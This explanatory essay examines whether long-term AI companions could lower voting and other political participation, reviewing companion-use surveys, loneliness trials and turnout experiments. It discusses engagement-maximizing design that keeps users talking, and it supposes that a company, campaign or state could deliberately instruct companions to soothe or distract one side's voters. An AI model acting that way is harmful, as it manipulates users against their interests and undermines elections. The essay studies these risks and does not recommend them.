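# Long-term AI companions and political demobilization

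## What the question is and what it takes to answer it

An AI companion is an AI system that a person talks to repeatedly for company or emotional support. Some companies sell products for this, and many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT the same way. Political demobilization is a fall in political participation, such as voting, going to meetings or joining protests, among people who would otherwise have taken part. The question is whether a companion that people have come to trust over a long relationship could demobilize them without telling them anything false.

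Suppose a woman comes home angry because the council has decided to close the library at the end of her road. Opponents of the closure are meeting at half past seven that evening. She tells her AI companion about the decision, as she tells it about most things. It replies sympathetically, helps her see the decision in proportion, and mentions that the council can still change its mind. After forty minutes she feels better, and she stays at home. Everything the companion said was true, and she would probably call the conversation helpful.

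There are three proposed routes to demobilization, and any of them could explain why she stayed home. The first is soothing, where the conversation may have eased the anger that would have made her go. The second is attention, where it may only have used up the time. The third is social substitution, which means time and closeness with an AI taking the place of time and closeness with people. Without the AI, she might have phoned a neighbour who was going and would have offered her a lift.

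The companion may also have made no difference, because she would never have gone. Most of the difficulty in applying the definition is in establishing what she would have done "otherwise", since nobody can watch the same woman spend the same evening without the companion. The conversation could instead have made her more likely to go, since a companion can look up where the meeting is and help her write three sentences to read out there.

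### Three versions of the worry

In the mildest version, demobilization is an unintended side effect. A company builds a companion that comforts people, and the comfort eases some of their political anger along with their other distress. Nobody has done anything wrong, and a user who understood this effect might well choose the companion again.

A harsher version blames design for engagement. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to make its product hard to leave. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that developers typically train models to win approval in short, isolated exchanges, while people go on to use them for months. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale for relationship-seeking, meaning showing warmth, personality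 and personal interest in order to build a bond with the user. The scores rose by almost a point a year. In a US survey from May 2026, reported in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of people who use AI for social or emotional purposes said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking. None of this means that any company wants its users to skip elections, and this version of the argument doesn't require it.

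A company, a campaign or a state could also deliberately instruct a companion to calm or distract the people it expects to vote for the other side. The aim would be differential demobilization, which falls more heavily on one side's supporters and so can change an election result. This needs control over the system, some knowledge of each user's politics, and secrecy. Demobilization that arises as a by-product needs none of these, but it could also change a result if companion users happen to favor one side.

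These versions need different evidence. If demobilization is a by-product of AI companions, it should show up in the average behaviour of ordinary people using ordinary products. If companions are deliberately used to demobilize people, that average might barely change, and the effort might be visible only in the system's instructions or in its effects on one group of voters.

Several writers have published versions of this worry, with very different degrees of confidence. In *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, the lawyer Ana Catarina de Alencar (2025) wrote that companions "may be contributing to the erosion of community bonds, public deliberation, and collective action". She draws on social theory, chiefly the work of the philosopher Byung-Chul Han and the sociologist Sherry Turkle, and offers no data on turnout. She argues that companions offer company without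 friction, that democracy depends on people who can tolerate friction, and that habitual users may lose that ability.

Hansen-Staszyński (2025), in *Artificial companionship and societal resilience*, proposes a longer causal chain, in which compulsive chatbot use deepens loneliness, and loneliness leads to antidemocratic attitudes and changes in the motivation to vote. He calls this chain "partly speculative", which is fair. Many users could experience the opposite effect, since he reports that general chatbot users tend to be less lonely. If loneliness keeps people from voting, a companion that relieves it should raise turnout. His chain also leads to radicalization at least as much as to withdrawal, and a radicalized person may be very politically active.

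The most confident claim on this question, which also has the least support, comes from an opinion column. MediaPost's *The Next Digital Crisis Isn't Misinformation* says that "when friction disappears, democracy suffers" and cites a fall of almost 40% in face-to-face socializing among young US adults since 2003, but most of that period was before ChatGPT. No study appears to have measured voter turnout among companion users, so any view relies on combining evidence gathered for other purposes.

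### How many people have an AI companion

It makes more sense to define a companion by how people use it than by its label. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app marketed for companionship, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as a confidant.

People's own labels are not much more reliable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied 1,131 American adults on Character.AI, a platform where users chat with invented characters. Only 11.8% picked companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Zhang and colleagues concede that "companionship" is a debated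 word because it suggests a mutual bond that may not exist. Here it describes what people do, whether or not the bond is mutual.

Because the definition is this loose, estimates of how many people have a companion depend heavily on the question asked. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of this use (68%) was of general chatbots, and only 5% was of products made for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were the most likely to use AI this way.

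US estimates of AI companion use differ mostly because they define it differently. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center put "AI companion users" at 27% of adult internet users. The 27% includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was to amuse themselves. About a fifth of that group had turned to AI when lonely, or roughly 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. The 31% of the group who consider their chatbot a friend make up about 8% of adult internet users.

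Young adults stand out. One in five Americans under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, as Pew's breakdown by age, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows. For those too young to vote the numbers are a muddle:

- In autumn 2025, 64% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 used chatbots. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found that 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.
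- A year later, 77% of teenagers had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). That covers chatbot use of every kind, and only 11% of the teenage users said they enjoyed it a lot.
- The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, questioned more than 5,500 students. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the share who use AI both for schoolwork and "as companions", or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed, as nearly two-thirds. An earlier preview of the same research by The Jed Foundation (2026) put those who talk to AI for companionship at just over one in ten. The students came from schools enrolled in the charity's own programmes, so neither number stands for the whole country.

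Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries outside the United States and found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). About 93% also had at least one strong in-person friendship, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this generation has replaced people with AI.

People who have a regular and trusted relationship with an AI, the group that matters most for this question, therefore seem to be a single-digit percentage of adults and a larger share of the young. The group is probably growing. In one youth survey, reported in ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support*, 19.1% had used a chatbot for mental health support, up from 13% a year before.

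### The calculus of voting

Political scientists have a standard way to write down why anyone votes. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, set it out in the form that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave it in 1968. A citizen votes if

pB + D > C

Here p is the probability that her vote decides the election. B is how much better off she would be if her preferred candidate won. D is the benefit she gets from voting, whoever wins, and C is the time and effort voting takes.

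Suppose victory for her side is worth £10,000 to her and her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million. Then pB is one penny. Almost nobody would vote for the sake of a penny, so in a large election the decision depends on whether D exceeds C.

But what is in D? Gerber and colleagues split it into an inner part, D_I, which is the good feeling of having done one's duty, and an outer part, D_E, which is the pride or shame that comes from thinking that others might find out:

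D ≈ β₁D_I + β₂D_E

The outer part depends on how likely it is that others will find out:

D_E = π(α + β₃D_I) / β₂

In this expression π is the probability, as the citizen sees it, that other people will learn whether she voted, and α is how much such social consequences matter to her. The weights β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. The remaining one, β₃, lets duty and publicity interact. If it is positive, dutiful people care most about being seen to vote. If it is negative, publicity spoils some of the private satisfaction. Putting the pieces together, β₂ cancels and the rule becomes: vote if

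pB + β₁D_I + απ + β₃πD_I > C

Gerber and colleagues built this formula for an experiment in Michigan, in which letters promising to reveal people's voting records to their household or neighbours raised turnout substantially. The formula is just as useful for working out what a companion would have to change.

Social substitution has the most obvious place in it. If a companion replaces friends who would have asked on election day whether she had voted, π falls. If she comes to care less what those friends think, α falls. When π falls, she loses the size of the drop multiplied by (α + β₃D_I).

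In this example, everything is measured in minutes of trouble, and pB and β₃ are ignored. Voting is 30 minutes of trouble for her. Duty is worth 20, α is 24 and π is 0.5, so the total benefit is 20 + (24 × 0.5) = 32 and she votes. If π falls to 0.4, the total benefit falls to 29.6 and she stays at home. Her neighbour, whose sense of duty is worth 40, votes either way. A small change in π affects only people for whom the benefit and the trouble of voting are nearly equal, so it can decide one person's behaviour but barely change average turnout.

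Attention works mainly through C, the cost of going out, which includes whatever she gives up by going. An absorbing conversation at home raises that cost. Character.AI users spent an average of 93 minutes a day with its chatbots in 2024, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection*. Attention can also act in a way the formula has no term for, because someone who hasn't noticed that there is an election never compares costs and benefits.

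In a large election, soothing an angry voter has to affect turnout through D_I, by weakening the satisfaction of acting on a conviction, or through C, by making the trip feel like more of a chore. It may also lower B, since an angry person feels that more is at stake, but p multiplies B, so halving B for the voter in the example above lowers pB by only half a penny. At the library meeting, with thirty people in the room, one more voice might count, so p is no longer tiny and a change in B can decide whether she goes. Soothing therefore has more ways to affect attendance at a council meeting than turnout in a national election, and evidence about meetings or protests does not carry over to turnout without further argument.

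A companion can also shift each of these terms toward voting. A reminder may strengthen D_I, and directions to the polling station lower C. A user who expects her companion to ask on Friday whether she voted may feel something like π, even though no person will find out whether she did.

### Correlations, trials and units

Zhang and colleagues found that people who mainly used Character.AI for companionship reported lower well-being, and that people with fewer friends were more likely to use it that way. This is a correlation, and the cause can't be determined from the data. Companionship with a chatbot might make people unhappy, or unhappy people might seek it out. Kayla Anderson, who led the JED research, made the same point about her own results to NPR. The Gallup researchers say they cannot tell whether AI companionship supplements human relationships or replaces them.

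If a survey found that AI companion users vote less than other people, companions might not be the cause. Their users are also younger, and young people vote less anyway, so the gap would appear even if companions had no effect. Statisticians can adjust for age, but not for something nobody measured. Turnout researchers know this problem well. People who profess a strong sense of civic duty vote more, but Gerber and colleagues observe that praising the virtue of voting may be "a symptom, not a cause, of being a voter".

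A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to treatments at random. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later difference too large for chance must come from the treatment. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial with companions, assigning people to versions of one model that were more or less relationship-seeking. But a trial can only measure the effect of the difference between its treatments. Comparing a warmer AI with a colder one shows the effect of warmth, not the broader effect of having a companion rather than none.

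Researchers running trials report differences between shares in percentage points. If turnout rises from 30% to 38%, it has risen by 8 points, though a journalist might call that a 27% increase. Turnout can mean the share of eligible people who vote or the share of registered people who vote, and the two can differ a good deal.

Feelings and attitudes have no natural unit, so researchers measure effects on them in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of answers on a scale. If answers on a 100-point anger scale typically lie about 20 points from the average, a treatment that lowers anger by 4 points has an effect of 0.2 SD. This lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Converting that effect into percentage points of turnout requires separate evidence on how much anger increases turnout.

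An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned a treatment, whether or not the person received it. Suppose researchers randomly assign a companion app to 1,000 people and half never open it. If the app lowers turnout by 2 percentage points among those who use it and has no effect on the rest, the intent-to-treat effect is a 1-point drop. Researchers compare everyone assigned the app with everyone not assigned it because people choose whether to open it, and those who do may differ from the others in ways that also affect turnout.

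## How weeks and months with an AI companion change people

All three routes to demobilization require a companion to change something in a person's daily life and the person to keep talking to it. Researchers have now followed people who talked to companions for weeks and months. They mostly agree that people become attached, but disagree about whether this reduces their contact with other people.

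### Attachment can grow while enjoyment fades

Kirk and colleagues varied an AI's warmth in graded steps. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Using thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one reserved, they found a direction in the model's internal calculations, called a steering vector, that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Adding the vector makes the model joke, confide, show interest in the user and claim experiences of its own, while subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength, and the trial used five settings from −1 to +1.

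Kirk and colleagues steered their models rather than telling them to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of an instruction like that. When they simulated users who asked for a change of style midway, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made very little difference. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout was similar across versions.

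In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and were growing to like the cold ones. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions of the AI, and faster with the warmer ones. Over the same weeks, people's sense that the AI understood them declined. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, so part of it may have been a reaction to losing access soon rather than a bond that had grown steadily all month.

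Kirk and colleagues also wanted evidence that did not rely on people's reports of their feelings. At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

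About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That share is hard to interpret because each person's trend in wanting is based on four weekly ratings, so some people would fall into this group by chance. The difference between versions of the AI is more informative. The pattern appeared in one more person for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and in one more for every 11 when warmth was combined with emotional topics.

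Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. The median commercial model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of 0.28, more than halfway to that peak.

If this holds outside a trial, people may keep using a companion even after it stops delighting them. But participants were paid £12 an hour, so their attendance is weak evidence. Their expectations about future use are better evidence. Those who had used the warm versions rated their chance of seeking AI companionship again about 6 points higher than those who had used the cold ones.

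### Mood improves for a while and loneliness mostly doesn't

People in the emotional conversations recorded their mood before and after each one. The warm versions left them about 2.5 points more positive than the cold ones did, but the warm versions improved their mood less as the month went on.

Warmth also had no apparent lasting effect. After four weeks, the difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (a combination of wellbeing, anxiety and depression) and 0.04 SD for social health (loneliness and social connectedness). The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out effects much larger than a tenth of an SD in either direction, which makes this a convincing null result, though only for warmth.

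People who discussed their feelings for a month ended it with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed their feelings were no worse off, and those who debated policy were slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that talking about feelings was a missed opportunity but did no direct harm. They did not report on political activity.

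Other researchers have found larger benefits over shorter periods. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, described in Knowledge at Wharton, talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. The benefit appeared again when people had such a conversation every day for a week.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues then tested whether this kind of relief lasts. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Some texted "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

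Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot Sam than after journaling. But two weeks later, loneliness had fallen by around 9% among those who texted a person and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Li told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely when asked right after a chat, which may be why De Freitas and colleagues got a different result.

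Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li's explanation is that students had nobody to look after in return, which is consistent with the messages, where students showed far less empathy toward Sam than toward each other. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Another possible explanation, then, is that seeing each other in person helped. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with.

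A third of the students in human pairs swapped contact details afterwards. This is the most useful detail for social substitution, because a stranger, unlike Sam, can become a friend who invites you to things. But Li and colleagues did not test whether chatting with Sam made students see less of other people, and UBC warns in its account of the experiment against reading it as evidence that chatbots make anyone lonelier.

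Two other trials measured people's social lives more directly. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing with real people or dependence on the chatbot. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and socialized less.

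In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle, a comparison activity without AI, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof that they had done the activity. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

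With fewer than 80 people in each group, though, a trial like this can reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it would probably miss a smaller but still noticeable increase in loneliness caused by a companion.

One difference appeared after one and two weeks, when the Replika users expressed a stronger desire than the players for company, support or someone to talk to. If Replika had been satisfying their need for company, they should have wanted these things less than the players did. The difference had disappeared by day 21, so I wouldn't give it much weight.

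Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on the finding that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships with family and friends. This may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Wordle players who attributed humanlike qualities to the game also reported larger effects on their relationships, and the game is unlikely to have caused them.

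### Comparing a companion with ordinary life

Most of these trials could hardly have detected displacement, the loss of time with people that social substitution involves. Two had no comparison group that went without an AI. Guingrich and Graziano's comparison group spent the same amount of time on a solitary screen activity. If ten minutes with Replika reduces time with friends, ten minutes of Wordle probably does too, so comparing the groups would not reveal the loss.

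In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of a large sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked. The other half continued as usual, providing the comparison group that researchers need to find displacement.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a study of 12,365 people. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, though they enjoyed the conversations. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

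This is the best evidence of displacement so far. The dinners are especially useful because people can count them more easily than they can rate their loneliness. Fréget and colleagues had also planned to look for a social effect. Their entry in a public trial registry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists real-life interactions among the outcomes.

The results still call for some caution because a trial with about 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference of around 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect could be statistically clear and still small. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported on themselves. Someone who has spent a month confiding in a chatbot may report eating alone more often only because they pay more attention to it.

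The instruction to be personal may also have contributed to the effect. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might in some cases prolong brooding or reinforce a grievance, leaving someone less inclined to go out. A daily diary about one's troubles might do the same. A journaling group could help separate the effect of the AI from that of dwelling on personal troubles. Li and colleagues included one, but they studied students with much less at stake, and the French trial had no such group. If Fréget is right about grievances, some of these users were also becoming more upset rather than being soothed.

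### What a year of use looks like

The longest trial lasted four weeks, which is short for a relationship. Evidence on longer periods comes from repeated surveys of people who were not assigned to different conditions.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Every four months, participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt and how often they had used chatbots socially, including for advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% were using chatbots this way at any one time, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

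People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and those whose use had increased then tended to feel more isolated. Dunigan Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He warned against calling the pattern a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be causing both.

The link from chatbot use to later isolation relied on one question about how isolated people felt. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people with less connection still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory. On this evidence, I'm more confident that loneliness leads people to use chatbots than that chatbots make them lonely.

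Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied heavier users in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 people on Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, about a quarter had stopped using it. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to be using it for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason for using it.

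Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person. The standardized coefficient was −0.17, so someone whose engagement was one standard deviation above average was, on average, 0.17 standard deviations below average in face-to-face contact.

The −0.17 SD for in-person contact can be roughly converted into minutes. Participants reported their contact on a six-step scale, from under ten minutes a day to more than three hours. Zhang and colleagues used the same scale to ask about time with chatbots, and those answers had an SD of about 1.4 steps. If in-person contact varied as much, −0.17 SD is about a quarter of a step, or around 15 minutes a day where a step is an hour wide.

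Zhang and colleagues call their explanation displacement, but they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's contact fell. People who had always seen few others, and who liked Character.AI for that reason, would produce the same association. The adjustments for age, gender, relationship status and length of chatbot use don't rule this out, because none of them measures how much company a person had at the start.

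Another difficulty is that 63% of the original participants didn't complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had been less happy and less intense users at the start, and were more often single. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this drop may partly reflect the fact that happier people were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction for dropout, which helps much less with differences they hadn't measured than with those they had.

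### Who chooses a companion

Lonely people may be more likely to choose AI companions, and this alone could produce a large gap in human contact between users and non-users. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are isolated and spend one hour a day with others, while the remaining 800 spend three. Half of the isolated people and a tenth of the rest use a companion, which has no effect on anyone. Users would still average about 1.9 hours a day with others, compared with about 2.8 for non-users.

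Suppose 180 companion users average 1.9 hours a day with other people, 820 non-users average 2.8, and the companion causes none of the difference. A survey would still show that users get almost an hour less human contact a day.

Real users probably do differ in this way. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that companion users interviewed for a study of Replika often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. The same researchers compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people and found more signs of loneliness and depression among the Replika users. Matching people on their posts removes some of the problem, but some people may never post about a recent bereavement.

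Folk and Dunn's surveys found that people did not use chatbots more after breakups, house moves and other upheavals. Sudden misfortune may therefore do less to increase chatbot use than a long-standing lack of company.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. Everyone surveyed already used companions, so the study avoids the selection bias that comes from comparing users with non-users. Selection can still affect the results because people choose how much to use them.

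Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot, and the kind they got made little difference. Participants chose for themselves how long to talk, and those who talked more tended to be lonelier. The trial neither establishes nor rules out that chatbots isolate people, because the researchers didn't randomize how much people used them.

### Why a null result in a trial is weak reassurance

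Selection effects make the observational studies look too alarming. The trials look too reassuring, mainly because participants used the companions so little. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, twenty conversations of five to ten minutes each totaled 100 to 200 minutes in a month. An average Character.AI user spends that long on the app in a day or two. So little use, spread over four weeks, is unlikely to change a person's friendships.

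Paying participants is also a problem, and it could bias the results either way. People who would have lost interest after three days keep talking for the money, which dilutes any effect on those who would choose a companion on their own. But participants who are asked to talk for ten minutes can also stop at ten minutes, while someone who opens the app because she wants to may talk for hours.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people in trials form anything like a real relationship with the AI. Once a week for four weeks, 110 people who already had AI companions talked to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built. By the third week, they were coming to see it much as they saw their own companion. This is encouraging, at least for trials that recruit existing users. However, the finding concerns people's perceptions of a chatbot, which can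 form in an hour, and not their habits, which take months to form.

Dropout badly weakens the year-long surveys but matters less in the trials, since Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of their participants and Guingrich and Graziano kept 85%. So I would trust the trials on what they measured, mostly the effects of small doses and differences in style. The French trial is the exception because its comparison group lived normally, and it is also the one that found displacement.

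### How much displacement to assume

It is reasonable to assume that an adult who starts having a short personal conversation with an AI every day will spend slightly less time with other people. This assumption relies heavily on one trial. Null results from other studies do little to contradict it, given what those researchers were comparing.

For heavy users, 15 minutes a day for each standard deviation of engagement is a sensible high estimate. Selection probably inflates it, perhaps by a lot, and the true figure could be zero. It could also be larger for a minority, since no trial has assigned anyone to use a companion for an hour and a half a day for a year, and an average may not show that a few people have stopped going out.

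People with very little company may lose nothing by using an AI companion, because they have less human contact for it to displace. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, thinks companions might help isolated people such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. The pilot had no comparison group, so the result only suggests that the chatbot helped.

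Attachment to an AI also can't be used to measure how much time with other people it displaces. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants grew sadder about losing a warm AI, but their social health did not measurably change. Even a reliable count of lost hours would not show who the person would have spent them with. One dinner with someone who asks about the election may affect turnout much more than several with people who never mention it.

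## How other people get us to vote and what happens when they are replaced

Losing other people's company can lower turnout only if that company was raising it. People whose friends vote are more likely to vote, but that could be because politically minded people befriend and marry each other. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change who reminds a person to vote, or how much others will know about her voting, and then check public records to see whether she voted. Many American states publish this information for each registered voter, though never whom she voted for.

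### Letters that told the neighbours

Gerber and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments before Michigan's primary election in August 2006. They took 180,002 households of registered voters, sent nothing to 99,999 of them and sent each of the others one of four letters 11 days before the vote. Every letter urged the household to do its civic duty, but the letters differed in who would find out whether the people in it voted.

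| Letter | Who would find out | Turnout | Gain over no letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No letter | | 29.7% | |
| Civic Duty | Nobody | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Hawthorne | Researchers, who promised not to tell anyone | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Self | Other people in the household | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
| Neighbors | The household and people living nearby | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

The Self letter listed which members of the household had voted in two 2004 elections and promised an updated chart after the primary. The Neighbors letter also listed the neighbors' voting records and implied that the neighbors would see the household's record too.

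An appeal to duty alone raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, and telling people that others would know whether they voted raised it by as much as 6.3 more. A single campaign letter usually raises turnout by less than a point. The Neighbors letter cost 30 cents and worked about as well as a canvasser at the door.

In the calculus of voting, the letters raised π, a person's estimate of the chance that others will learn whether she voted. Gerber and colleagues used past voting as a stand-in for duty and found no appreciable difference in how publicity affected more and less dutiful people, so β₃, the weight that ties publicity to duty, is about zero. Losing the people who would know whether she voted therefore removes the same push toward voting however dutiful a person is, though a dutiful person is more likely to vote anyway.

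Only 17.7% of registered voters took part in Michigan's primary. In *Social Pressure and Voting*, Rogers, Green and colleagues (2017) studied a version of the Neighbors letter that a campaign group sent before Wisconsin's 2012 vote on whether to remove its governor. Turnout there was much higher, at 65.4% among people who received no letter. The letter's effect was smaller than in Michigan but still sizable, especially among people who seldom vote.

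The people who got the Wisconsin letter were also more likely to vote in the presidential election five months later, and extra attention from campaigns did not explain it. Voting seems to be partly a habit, as Coppock and Green (2016) conclude in *Is Voting Habit Forming?* using the records of millions of voters. If an AI companion replaces the friend who used to ask about voting, a regular voter may keep voting out of habit, but someone who misses one election because nobody prompted them may be more likely to miss the next.

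### Being asked

People are much more likely to be asked by a friend or relative whether they voted than to get a letter threatening to expose them for not voting. *Voting to Tell Others* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much turnout depends on that question.

They start from a simple model. Say that looking like a voter is worth s_V to her, looking like a non-voter is worth s_N, and telling a lie costs her L. If she voted, she can say so and get s_V. If she didn't, she can admit it and get s_N, or lie and get s_V − L. She will pick whichever is better. So if she would rather look like a voter, having actually voted improves each of these conversations by s_V − s_N or by L, whichever is smaller. If she expects the question N times, voting gains her

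N × min(s_V − s_N, L)

The question gives her a reason to vote only if she cares what the questioner thinks and would be uncomfortable lying.

To put dollar values on these terms, DellaVigna and colleagues sent surveyors to 13,197 households in the suburbs of Chicago in 2011. In each household, either every registered member had voted in the 2010 congressional election or none had. Some households found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, and some of the flyers said the survey would be about voting. This warning cut the share of non-voters who opened the door by about a fifth, an effect comparable in size to a $10 payment's.

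The surveyors also offered people a shorter survey or an extra $5 if they said they hadn't voted. Many non-voters falsely claim to have voted, and the offer cut the share who did so by 12 percentage points. Among voters, the share who denied having voted rose by only 2 points.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate from these reactions that the average person values looking like a voter rather than a non-voter to a surveyor at about $7, and values not having to lie about it at about the same. Most of the value of looking like a voter comes from avoiding the shame of saying they didn't vote. On average, people would rather not be asked, even when they can truthfully say yes. Respondents remembered about five people asking them after the 2010 election. Each time, having voted saves a person only the smaller of the two amounts, because a non-voter can either admit it or lie. The smaller amount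 varies from person to person and averages well under $7, so the estimated value of being able to truthfully say yes all five times is around $15, not $35.

The model predicts that turnout would fall by 2 points, from 60%, if everybody stopped asking others whether they voted. This estimate is especially useful for the question about companions because it concerns removing social contact, whereas the Michigan letters added pressure. It is still a prediction, though, and DellaVigna and colleagues tested the model in real elections with flyers announcing that researchers would come back and ask about voting. Turnout rose by 1.3 points in 2010 and 0.1 points in 2012, compared with a predicted 0.3, and neither result was clearly distinguishable from zero. The 2-point estimate could also be too low, because it is based on how people feel about answering a stranger's questionnaire, and most people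 care more about what their family thinks.

### Closeness matters more than wording

The people who most influence whether we vote usually live with us. In two experiments reported in *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to homes with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, for comparison, a pitch about recycling. In both experiments, about 60% of the appeal's effect on turnout passed to the other voter in the home. An appeal that raised turnout by 10 points among those who heard it would raise it by about 6 points among the people they lived with.

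A British experiment found even more spread between housemates. Florian Foos and Eline de Rooij arranged phone calls to two-voter households in Birmingham before the 2012 election for the local police commissioner. *Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) reanalyzes the experiment and estimates that a call raised turnout by about 7 percentage points among people who took it when their housemate got none, and by about 10 points among people who got no call but whose housemate did. It would be surprising if a call affected the housemate more than the person who took it, so the difference between the two estimates probably doesn't mean much. It seems safe to conclude, though, that influence within a household is strong.

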